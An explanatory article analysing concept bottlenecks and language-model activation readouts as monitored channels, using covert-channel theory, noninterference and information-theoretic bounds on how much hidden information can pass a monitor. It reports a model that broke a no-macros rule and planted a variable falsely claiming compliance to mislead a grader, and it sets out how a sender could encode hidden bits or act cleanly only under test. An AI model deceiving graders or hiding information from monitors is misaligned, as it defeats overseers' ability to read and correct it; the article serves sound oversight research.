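# Concept bottlenecks as monitored channels and the covert channels that can defeat them

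## What a concept bottleneck is, and why it can be seen as a channel

A concept bottleneck is a human-readable layer in a machine-learning system, such as a list of named concepts ("black wing", "curved beak") or a short text. Designers place it so that information about the input must pass through it to affect the output. An overseer who reads the layer should then see what the system acts on, and can correct any errors there. Image classifiers with such layers go back at least to 2009. More recently, researchers have used the same idea to make the internal states of language models readable.

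All this assumes that the layer carries only what its labels say. But the layer is a communication channel, because one part of the system writes it and another reads it, and a channel can carry more than its readable meaning. If 0.83 and 0.85 would work equally well as the score for "black wing", the choice between them may pass information about the beak to the next part of the network. Computer security researchers have studied such problems as "covert channels" since the early 1970s, and information theory provides the units for measuring them.

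### From photograph to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its standard form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They tested it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. The bird dataset, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species and has since become the usual benchmark.

A photograph *x* enters a concept encoder *g*, an image-recognition network whose 112 output units each score one attribute of the bird. The list of scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), is the bottleneck. A label predictor *f* predicts the species from this list, so the whole model is *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)), and the photograph can affect the prediction only through the scores. For the birds, *f* is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. A concept can cross the bottleneck as a yes or no (a hard concept) or as a graded score (a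 soft concept), and Koh and colleagues mostly use soft concepts.

The encoder needs labelled examples of each concept. Annotators had marked the CUB photographs for 312 attributes, with many errors. Koh and colleagues smoothed the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. They then kept only the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species, because, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains, attributes with few positive examples are hard to predict. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that every photograph of a species now has the same labels, so an encoder that recognises a crow by any means can get all of the crow's concepts right without using the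 wing.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In *independent* training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and *g* learns to predict those labels, and the two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In *sequential* training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* actually produces.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once, by minimising the error on the species plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts.

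The independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network with no concepts 17.5%. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the concepts wrong. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts to improve task performance, and this is how the joint model closes most of the gap to the ordinary network. The change improves accuracy but can mislead an overseer, because a modified concept keeps its old name.

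The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a concept by hand. A birder who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can overwrite those scores, and *f* then recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels. On the x-rays, where the model uses ten concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of them cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, in one jointly trained x-ray model with λ set very low, replacing the scores with the true concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the predictor had come to depend on what the scores actually contained, which differed from the true concepts.

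### Two bottlenecks for reading language models

A language model processes text in tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Nobody can read these directly, but two recent tools pass them through a human-readable bottleneck.

The Predictive Concept Decoder comes from the AI research organisation Transluce. Huang, Choi and colleagues built it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model (*Predictive Concept Decoders*, 2025). At every token, an encoder takes the activations of one middle layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes how strongly each of 32,768 learned concepts is present. It keeps the 16 strongest, with their strengths, and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix turns these 16 weighted concepts back into 4,096 numbers. The decoder, a lightly retrained copy of the same language model,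 receives these numbers with a question in plain English, such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?", and answers it. The encoder does not receive the question, and the decoder gets information about the activations only through the 16 concepts, so the encoder must pick concepts that serve many different questions. Huang and colleagues first trained both parts together to predict how passages of web text continue, then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions. The concepts have no names during training. An automated procedure later writes a description of each one, based on the passages that activate it most.

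Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses a text as its bottleneck, where the decoder uses a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts from three copies of a language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies an activation *h*, which is a list of numbers. The verbalizer receives *h* in its prompt, where a word would normally go, and writes a text *z* of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the model's lower layers, takes *z* and produces a list of numbers meant to match *h*. Training reduces the average squared distance between this output and *h*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer match. Before this stage, the researchers train both the verbalizer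 and the reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so the texts start out as readable English. The finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

### Sender, receiver and monitor

All three systems have a sender that writes the bottleneck and a receiver that turns it into an output.

| System | Sender | What crosses the bottleneck | Receiver | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
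| Concept bottleneck model (CUB) | Concept encoder | 112 concept scores | Label predictor | Bird species |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Linear encoder | 16 of 32,768 concepts per token, with strengths | Retrained copy of the language model | Answer to a question about the model |
| Natural language autoencoder | Verbalizer | Text of under 500 tokens | Reconstructor | Copy of the activation |

The monitor is the person or program that reads the bottleneck to judge what the model is doing. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. Huang and colleagues checked this surprising answer against the concept lists, and in 48 of the 50 cases found a strongly active concept whose description mentions legal contexts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the bottleneck texts contained signs that Claude thought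 it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

The monitor has a weaker position in training than the receiver. In the bird model, the concept error gives the monitor some protection by tying each score to a human label. The other two systems have no such tie. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts are legible to the decoder, a "(very rough) proxy for the human". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it so, they rely on the readable starting point and a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer drifts.

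Security researchers studied this arrangement long ago. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program may do its job perfectly and still leak the data to the program's owner. It can write the data to a file that the owner opens later. It can also use covert channels, which Lampson describes as "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load it puts on the machine, which another program can observe. Or it can encode the data in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, which the owner must receive. Restricting the bill's format can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson writes that eliminating it takes "more far-reaching measures".

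A concept bottleneck is much more like the bill than like the load on the machine, because it exists to transfer information. Information hidden in it therefore does not pass through a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999) described how the field had since come to count storage among the covert channels and to class the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". In information hiding, two parties may talk but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide other information in the permitted content. For bottlenecks it is more useful to define a covert channel broadly, as any way of passing information that a system's rules do not permit or intend. Leakage is then the information in a bottleneck beyond what the true values of its concepts contain.

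Lampson's customer has no one who reads every message. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons added such a reader in his prisoners' problem, published in 1984. Two accomplices sit in separate cells and can communicate only by messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to insert a forged message. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to plan their escape, so they must hide the plan in messages that look innocent. The problem came from schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, where the host of a communication channel needs to check that it carries only the agreed message.

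Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the smallest case. Suppose each permitted message has two coded forms that decode to the same words. The warden decodes whichever form arrives and correctly finds the words harmless, but a receiver who can tell the forms apart learns one extra bit from which one was sent. Simmons named the channel "subliminal" because the warden cannot detect it even though it exists in the open. A text bottleneck offers similar choices, because two paraphrases may mean the same to the monitor while the receiver, a neural network, responds to them differently.

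### Measuring what passes

How much could a sender hide in this way? The information theory of Claude Shannon provides three quantities for an answer, all in bits.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes anything. For a variable *X* whose values *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). If all 200 bird species are equally likely, the entropy of the species is log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits.

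*Mutual information* is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another: *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* once *Y* is known. Suppose "black wing" is true of 50 of the 200 species. A truthful yes leaves 50 candidates and a truthful no leaves 150, so the remaining uncertainty is ¼ log₂ 50 + ¾ log₂ 150 ≈ 6.83 bits, and the concept reveals 7.64 − 6.83 = 0.81 bits about the species.

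The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry per use. It is written *C* = max *I*(*X*;*Y*), where *X* is what the sender puts in, *Y* is what the receiver gets, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions the sender could use to choose its signals. A channel that delivers a yes-or-no signal intact has a capacity of 1 bit. If noise flips the signal 11% of the time, the capacity falls to about 0.5 bits.

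The last two quantities differ for the "black wing" slot. Truthful use sends 0.81 bits through it, but the slot can carry 1 bit, and a sender that ignores the wing's color can use all of that capacity for something else. This is why Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, measured covert channels by their capacity. Noise lowers the capacity but doesn't necessarily make the channel safe. Lampson observed that, with suitable coding, a program can send data reliably through any nonzero effect it has on the system, however small. A channel with a low rate can also be unsafe, because some secrets are short. At one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key can leak in under nine minutes.

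### Accident and intent

Lampson's program and Simmons's prisoners leak on purpose. A bird classifier has no purposes and can leak all the same. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce error, and if a slight shift in the "black wing" score helps to separate two species, training will tend to keep the shift, whatever that does to the meaning of the score. The effect may be large: common bird models identify over 70% of birds, as Saralajew and colleagues note, where classifiers that work from the annotators' own marks manage about 37%, though errors in the marks account for some of the difference. Text can go the same way. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the preliminary training on summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. (In the finished systems they found little evidence of hidden codes.)

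To signal deliberately, the sender must also represent the fact that a monitor reads the bottleneck, have a goal that hiding information would serve, and have a code that the receiver can use. The bird encoder cannot do this, and neither can the encoder of the Predictive Concept Decoder, which consists of one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. The verbalizer is harder to rule out because it is a full copy of a capable language model.

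There is some evidence that such models will try to mislead an overseer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put a variable in its script asserting that it had used none. The autoencoder's text for that moment described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. These texts sometimes contain false claims, so the model's reasoning is less certain than the fact that it wrote the false variable. The case makes it more plausible that a model would try to deceive an overseer, but it involved no accomplice or secret code, so it leaves open whether two models could agree on a hidden language.

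Which measure of leakage an overseer should use depends on whether the leak is accidental or deliberate. Accidental leakage is a fixed property of a trained model, and tests on ordinary inputs can estimate its average size as mutual information. A deliberate sender could follow the rules in every test and use the channel only when it matters. An average over ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how much such a sender could leak, and the channel's capacity is a safer measure.

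Lampson's note touches on three questions that apply to any concept bottleneck: whether an overseer can detect leakage, and whether a designer can bound or prevent it. Lampson remarks that a customer who gets wrong results can at least show them to someone, whereas a leak generally leaves no indication that it happened. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he recommends limiting the channel's capacity, which is easier than preventing leakage entirely. His rule for prevention is that the customer must determine everything the program puts into the channel, including the amount on the bill. Following this rule in a concept bottleneck would require an overseer to work out the concepts independently, which is the encoder's job.

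## The rule a bottleneck should obey: noninterference and permitted release

Lampson described leaks by example. In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formally defined the absence of leaks, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group sees. The definition covers leaks by any route, because it refers only to a system's inputs and outputs.

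### Two users on one machine

Suppose Alice has clearance for secret material, Bob does not, and they share a computer with 10 gigabytes of disk space. Alice saves a secret file of 3 gigabytes. Bob cannot open it, but he can see that free space has dropped from 10 gigabytes to 7. A program running on Alice's behalf could send Bob a message by saving and deleting files. The machine therefore violates noninterference, even though its file permissions work. Giving each user a fixed 5 gigabytes would close this channel.

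Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition as a test on sequences of commands. The machine starts in a state *s*₀, and each command moves it to a new state and returns an output to the user who gave it. After a sequence of commands α, the machine is in the state run(*s*₀, α). The sequence purge(α, Bob) is α with all of Alice's commands deleted. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every command *b* that Bob could give next,

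output(run(*s*₀, α), *b*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, Bob)), *b*).

In the example, α is Alice's one command, the purged sequence is empty, and *b* is Bob's question about free space. The left side is 7 and the right side is 10.

This version protects what Alice does. It assumes that the machine holds no secrets at the start, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* point out. A photograph is a secret the system holds from the start, so a second version fits better. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers compare two runs of a program whose starting memories differ only in their secrets. The program satisfies noninterference if an observer who sees only the public part of memory cannot tell the runs apart.

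In a concept bottleneck, the input takes the place of the secret, and the receiver, which is the label predictor, takes the place of Bob. The purpose is different, however, because the label predictor is allowed to receive information about the input, such as the shape of a bird's beak, as long as it arrives in a form that the monitor can read.

Taken literally, noninterference would make the bottleneck useless. Nothing in the photograph could affect the scores, so the predictor could only guess, and with 200 equally common species it would be right 0.5% of the time. Ordinary programs have the same problem. A password checker that refuses a login reveals that the guess was wrong, and a program that publishes the average of some secret salaries reveals something about the salaries. As Sabelfeld and Myers note, both violate noninterference just by working as intended. Security researchers have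 therefore weakened the definition to restrict either the route that information takes or its content.

### Restricting the route

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. Unencrypted messages arrive on its "Red" side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The network needs to read the header to deliver the message, so the header goes through a second unit, the Bypass, which leaves it readable. The "Black" side recombines the header and body and sends the message out. Information may flow from Red to Black through Crypto or the Bypass, but never directly. Rushby calls this kind of policy channel control.

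The purge test cannot express this policy. If the policy forbids Red to interfere with Black, the test deletes everything Red did, including the messages that went properly through Crypto, and the device fails. Allowing the interference makes the device pass even if it sends secrets straight across. Rushby adopts Haigh and Young's solution, which deletes fewer actions. The test keeps an action by Red if Crypto or the Bypass acts after it, and deletes it otherwise. Black may then learn about an action by Red only if one of the two units had a chance to pass it on. Other researchers proposed rival definitions, and van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, studies which of them still hold when a designer divides a component into smaller ones.

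The standard concept bottleneck model satisfies channel control because its predictor has no connection to the photograph except through the scores. But channel control doesn't limit what the permitted components do, which Rushby calls "a separate problem". A Bypass that copied the secret body into the header would satisfy the policy, and so would a concept encoder that packed a description of the whole photograph into the decimals of its scores.

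### Restricting the content

Sabelfeld and Myers restrict the content with a condition called delimited release. The programmer names a function of the secret that the program may reveal, which they call an escape hatch. Whenever two secrets give this function the same value, the program must behave the same way towards the observer. Suppose a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. It must then produce the same public output for 4 and 10, but may produce different outputs for 4 and 7. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, write this as

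*m* mod 2 = *n* mod 2 ⟹ *s*(*m*) = *s*(*n*),

where *s*(*m*) is what the observer sees when the secret is *m*.

This condition catches a kind of fraud that channel control misses. Suppose a program is allowed to reveal the average of two salaries, 2,000 and 3,000. Swapping the two employees' salaries leaves the average at 2,500, so the public output must not change. If the program first overwrites both salaries with the first employee's and then publishes the "average", it publishes 2,000 before the swap and 3,000 after it, which violates the condition. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. The published number goes through the approved statement and has the approved name, but it is one person's salary. Joint training can similarly change a concept while keeping its name.

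Delimited release does not restrict the route information takes. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that is allowed to reveal the square of a secret number and does so without using the statement marked for that purpose. The program still satisfies delimited release because the observer learns only the square. They classify policies by what a system releases, who controls the release, where it happens and when. Delimited release falls under "what" and channel control under "where".

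A concept bottleneck needs to limit both the information that reaches the predictor and the route it takes. Without a limit on content, a score can carry information that its concept's name doesn't describe. If only the content is limited, the predictor could still receive the true concepts through another connection. This would give it no forbidden information, but a birder who corrected a score in the bottleneck might find that the correction had no effect.

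### The paired-input rule

For a bottleneck, the permitted release is the list of true concept values. Let *c*(*x*) be the true concepts of an input *x*, and let *M* be everything that the receiver gets. Delimited release then becomes the following rule:

if *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x*′), then *P*(*M* = *m* | *x*) = *P*(*M* = *m* | *x*′) for every *m*.

Two inputs with the same true concepts must give the receiver the same distribution of messages. The rule compares distributions because some senders are partly random. For example, a language model that samples its words can write different texts about the same activation.

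The rule makes two demands on the readable message, *b*:

- *No side path.* The output *ŷ* depends on the input only through the message, so *P*(*ŷ* | *b*, *x*) = *P*(*ŷ* | *b*).
- *Nothing extra.* The message depends on the input only through the true concepts, so *P*(*b* | *x*) = *P*(*b* | *c*(*x*)).

If both hold, then *P*(*ŷ* | *x*) = Σ *P*(*ŷ* | *b*) *P*(*b* | *c*(*x*)), where the sum runs over all messages *b*. The output then depends on the input only through its concepts, so two inputs with the same concepts get the same distribution of outputs. But matching output distributions don't guarantee that both conditions hold, because the predictor may ignore extra information in the scores. It may later learn to use that information if someone retrains it, so the rule applies to the messages as well as the outputs.

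Cryptographers use a rule of the same form for multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *SMT-Boosted Security Types and Correctness for Low-Level MPC* (2026) calls it "noninterference modulo output". The messages the parties exchange must reveal nothing about the secret inputs beyond what the result reveals. The result is the permitted release, as the list of concepts is for a bottleneck.

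"Everything that the receiver gets" includes whether a message arrives at all. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines noninterference for programs that call language models, but makes an exception that lets a secret influence whether a program finishes. It bounds the resulting leak by how often the program fails to finish. A bottleneck designer who made the same exception would need a similar bound, since a sender that stalls on certain inputs reveals something about them to the receiver.

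The rule limits what information the message carries, but not how it is encoded. Suppose an encoder swaps two concepts, putting the value for "curved beak" in the "black wing" slot and the value for "black wing" in the "curved beak" slot. The message still depends only on the true concepts, so the encoder obeys the rule, yet the monitor misreads both slots. Sabelfeld and Sands note more generally that permission to release a value amounts to permission to release any reversible recoding of it. An ordinary accuracy check on each concept would expose the swap.

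In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) apply a condition to each slot separately. The score *z*ⱼ in a slot may depend only on that slot's concept *c*ⱼ, so that *p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) = *p*(*z*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ), which forbids the swap. They point out that ordinary training has no such requirement. It rewards a score for containing its concept, whether or not the score also contains the entire photograph.

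### Three concepts, all correct on average

A sender can meet the slot-by-slot condition, get every concept right 90% of the time, and still break the paired-input rule. Take a bottleneck with three hard concepts, "black wing", "curved beak" and "long tail". One bird has a black wing, a straight beak and a long tail, so its true concepts are 1, 0, 1. Half of its photographs show it over the sea and half over land. The background is not among the concepts. The sender is partly random and produces these messages:

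| Message | Over the sea | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 (all correct) | 90% | 70% |
| 0 1 0 (all wrong) | 10% | 0% |
| 0 0 1 (only the wing wrong) | 0% | 10% |
| 1 1 1 (only the beak wrong) | 0% | 10% |
| 1 0 0 (only the tail wrong) | 0% | 10% |

Each concept is wrong in 10% of messages, both over the sea and over land. Over the sea all three are wrong together, while over land only one is ever wrong at a time. An auditor who counts the errors for each concept separately can't see this difference, but the receiver gets all three concepts at once and can use it to tell land from sea. If the receiver guesses "land" when exactly one concept is wrong and "sea" otherwise, it is right about all of the sea photographs and 30% of the land photographs, which is 65% overall, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

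The two columns should be identical, but they differ. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes one way to measure such a failure, as the largest difference in an output's probability between two inputs that should look alike. Here that difference is 20 percentage points, for the message in which everything is correct.

The trick works only because the errors in different slots are coordinated. Almudévar and colleagues add independent random noise to each slot of their model, so the slot-by-slot condition does guarantee the full rule there. That guarantee doesn't hold for text, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it.

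The paired-input rule is very strict. If an encoder makes more mistakes over the sea simply because birds there are further from the camera, its messages reveal something about the background, and it breaks the rule without any secret code or intent. The bird models of Koh and colleagues, which get about 3% of the concepts wrong, would satisfy the rule only if their errors were unrelated to any other feature of the photograph. That is implausible, since poor light and hidden wings cause errors. Real encoders will therefore almost always break the rule to some degree, and a useful measure has to show by how much, for instance in bits. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use software tools, similarly calls noninterference "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim".

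### Why single messages cannot settle the matter

A monitor usually reads one message at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* why checking messages individually cannot establish noninterference.

A trace is the record of a single run. Some requirements apply to each trace separately, such as "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". One bad trace proves a violation, and a system complies if all of its traces do. Noninterference can't be checked one trace at a time, because whether Bob may see 7 gigabytes free depends on what he would have seen in a different run, where Alice did nothing. It therefore applies to the set of all the system's traces. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, puts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness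 in this class.

Suppose the monitor reads the message 1 0 1 about the bird in the example. If it also has the photograph, it can confirm that all three values are correct. But a perfectly clean sender would send this message, and the sender in the table also sends it most of the time. The two senders differ in how often they send it for other photographs of the same bird, which the monitor can't learn from a single message.

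If a sender always gives the same message for the same input, then two runs whose inputs have the same true concepts but whose messages differ are enough to prove that it breaks the rule. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements 2-safety, because two runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Verifiers can check them by self-composition, which treats two copies of a system running side by side as one larger system. The requirement on pairs of runs then becomes a requirement on single runs of the larger system, and there are well-developed methods for proving requirements of that kind.

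An overseer can do something similar with a bird classifier by pasting the same bird onto a different background and comparing the scores. The CUB dataset also contains many ready-made pairs. The roughly 59 photographs of each species share their concept labels, so under the rule they should all produce the same scores. Some differences would have an innocent explanation, since a wing visible in one photograph may be hidden in another.

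A random sender is harder to test because two messages may differ by chance. The overseer has to run the sender many times on each input and compare how often each message appears. In the example, a few dozen runs for each background would usually be enough. Someone who only reads a log cannot do this test because they cannot rerun the sender.

Checking that the same messages are *possible* for both inputs can miss a leak. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice among the three left unspecified. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it passes the check. But a version that always chooses the secret bit also fits this description, and it reveals the secret every time. A text bottleneck could fail in the same way. The verbalizer might be able to produce either of two paraphrases for any activation, while a hidden detail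 of the activation determines which one it produces.

A pair can refute noninterference, but no finite number of matching pairs can prove it, because the sender may behave differently on a pair that nobody tried. A proof has to cover all inputs. Rushby's unwinding theorem provides a way to do this for conventional machines. The verifier first defines when two states of the machine look the same to Bob, and then shows three things: states that look the same give Bob the same outputs, they still look the same after any command, and none of Alice's commands changes how a state looks to Bob. It follows that no sequence of Alice's commands, however long, can affect what Bob sees. This works because the verifier can check a machine's commands one by one, but a neural encoder has no list of commands to check. Self-composition has a similar limit. *PACE* points out that it needs an adequate model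 of both runs, and that the code of an agent's tool may not show how the agent will choose the tool's inputs.

### What obedience costs

A model can obey the rule and still be perfectly accurate if the concepts fully determine the right answer, but often they do not. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of an image that changes from an apple into some other object while the concepts "red" and "edible" stay the same. A model that obeys the rule must treat the two images alike, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

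This sets a ceiling on accuracy. A model given only the true concepts does best by choosing the most common answer for each combination of them, which makes it right with probability Σ *P*(*c*) max *P*(*y* | *c*), where the sum runs over the combinations *c* and the maximum over the answers *y*. If two equally common species share all their concepts, for example, the model will get half of those birds wrong. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy above this ceiling, except in models with a deliberate side path. A model below the ceiling may also be leaking.

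Almudévar and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they are trained with a penalty for any variation in a score that its concept does not explain. On the MPI3D image dataset, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that describe other features of the scene. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 99.9% of the shapes right, and the model with the heaviest penalty got 24.9%. Both identified every concept correctly. Most of the ordinary model's success therefore came from information that the concepts do not contain, and its perfect concept accuracy did not reveal this.

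Accuracy fell less on photographs, from 77.6% to 73.5% on CUB and from 91.1% to 88.7% on a set of animal pictures. Removing all the leakage would probably reduce accuracy further, because the penalty removed only some of it. The scores reduced the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list by 3.8% in the ordinary CUB model, and still by 2.4% in the most heavily penalised one.

Preventing leakage reduces accuracy more when the list of concepts is short. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, whose predictor had never learned to use anything beyond the concepts, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model whose predictor also received 500 unlabelled numbers identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal because labels are expensive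 and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. He concludes that some leakage is worth accepting.

A designer who rejects that conclusion can try to raise the ceiling by adding concepts, though this also gives the monitor more to read. Language models can now propose concepts without human labelling, but Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

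## How many bits fit through a bottleneck

Each added yes-or-no concept also doubles the number of messages the encoder can send, and the concept values it sends need not be accurate. The number of possible messages limits how much information any encoder can pass, by accident or on purpose, and this limit can be calculated without knowing how the encoder works. Checking the concepts for accuracy lowers the limit, but can still leave room for more hidden information than the accuracy figure suggests.

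### Counting the messages

If a bottleneck has no side path, the receiver can learn about the input only from the message. The *data-processing inequality* expresses this in bits. If the output *ŷ* depends on the input *x* only through the message *b*, then

*I*(*x*;*ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*x*;*b*).

However cleverly the predictor processes the message, its output cannot contain more information about the photograph than the message did. To prove this, one splits the information that *b* and *ŷ* jointly contain about *x* in two ways:

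*I*(*x*;*b*,*ŷ*) = *I*(*x*;*b*) + *I*(*x*;*ŷ*|*b*) = *I*(*x*;*ŷ*) + *I*(*x*;*b*|*ŷ*).

The term *I*(*x*;*ŷ*|*b*) is the information about *x* that the output adds for someone who already has the message. It is zero when there is no side path. In that case, *I*(*x*;*ŷ*) is at most *I*(*x*;*b*), because the last term, *I*(*x*;*b*|*ŷ*), cannot be negative.

A message cannot contain more information than its entropy, which reaches its maximum of log₂ *N* bits when all *N* possible messages are equally likely. For a channel without noise, this maximum is also the capacity, as Hélouët and Roumy (2011) point out in *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*. Only messages that the receiver can tell apart count towards *N*. Lowe (2004) similarly defines the capacity of covert channels by counting the sender's behaviours that the receiver can distinguish.

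If the bird model's 112 concepts cross the bottleneck as yes-or-no values, they allow 2¹¹² different messages, or 112 bits. Naming one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.64 bits, so eight yes-or-no concepts would be enough. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels, so the true concepts also contain at most 7.64 bits, and an encoder that reports them accurately leaves at least 104 of the 112 bits unused. Espinosa Zarlenga's shorter list of 22 concepts still allows 22 bits, almost three times what naming a species takes, even though a predictor trained on their true values identified fewer than half of the birds.

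Graded scores raise the maximum number of bits. A score with two decimals can take 101 values from 0 to 1, so each slot can carry up to 6.66 bits and all 112 slots can carry about 746. If the computer stores each score as a 32-bit number, the maximum is 3,584 bits.

The Predictive Concept Decoder of Huang and colleagues selects 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ possible selections, so the selection alone can hold about 196 bits per token. The strengths of the 16 concepts also pass through, and could add up to 256 bits per token if each takes 16 bits to store. In the first stage of training, the decoder receives the concepts for 16 consecutive tokens, so the selections can hold about 3,130 bits even without the strengths. By then the language model has read only 32 tokens of web text. Assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token contains at most log₂ 100,000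 ≈ 16.6 bits, and the whole passage at most 531. The bottleneck therefore has room for the entire passage nearly six times over. The encoder probably uses much less of this capacity, since one matrix multiplication and a cut-off cannot produce an arbitrary code.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder writes texts of up to 500 tokens, so with the same assumed vocabulary, each text can carry at most 500 × 16.6, or about 8,300 bits. Readable text can hold far less, because most sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites the result that a message hidden in text that must look statistically normal can contain no more information than the entropy of that text.

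### The room that errors leave

A monitor who compares the concepts with the true labels can rule out most of the 2¹¹² messages. If the encoder sends *k* hard concepts and gets them wrong at an average rate *e*, how much information can it still pass beyond the true concepts?

Write the errors as a list *z* of *k* digits, with a 1 for every wrong concept and a 0 for every right one. Anyone who has the true concepts *c* can work out *z* from the message and the message from *z*. The bound then follows in four steps:

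1. The leakage is *I*(*x*;*b*|*c*), the information that the message contains about the input beyond the true concepts. It cannot exceed *H*(*b*|*c*), the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who has *c*.
2. Given *c*, the message and the error list determine each other, so *H*(*b*|*c*) = *H*(*z*|*c*), which is at most *H*(*z*).
3. The entropy of the whole list is at most the sum of the entropies of its digits. A digit that is 1 with probability *e* has entropy *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1−*e*) log₂(1−*e*).
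4. For a given average error rate, this sum is largest when every concept has the same rate. It is then *k* times *H*(*e*).

The leakage is therefore at most *k* × *H*(*e*) bits. If *e* is only an upper limit on the average rate, the bound still holds for any *e* up to one half, because *H*(*e*) increases until that point.

For 112 concepts and an error rate of 3%, *H*(*e*) is about 0.194 and the ceiling is 21.8 bits. At the error rates that Koh and colleagues measured, 3.1 to 3.4%, the ceiling is 22.3 to 24.0 bits. An accuracy of 97% allows an average of more than three wrong concepts per photograph, and the choice of which three are wrong can encode 17.8 bits by itself.

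| Average concept error | Ceiling with 22 concepts | Ceiling with 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.25 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1% | 1.8 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 3% | 4.3 bits | 21.8 bits |
| 10% | 10.3 bits | 52.5 bits |
| 50% | 22 bits | 112 bits |

The ceiling falls slowly as accuracy improves. To bring it below one bit, an encoder with 112 concepts could make only about one error in every 12 photographs. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) proves a similar relation for messages hidden in transmitted data. Letting the sender distort the data more never lowers the hiding capacity, which is zero when no distortion is allowed.

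These figures are upper bounds, and an actual sender may leak much less. For example, the sender with three concepts gets each one wrong 10% of the time, making its errors together over the sea but one at a time over land. Its bound is 3 × *H*(0.1) ≈ 1.41 bits, but if sea and land are equally common, its messages reveal only 0.21 bits about the background. This is because it sends the same correct message over both most of the time, and part of the variation in its errors is random.

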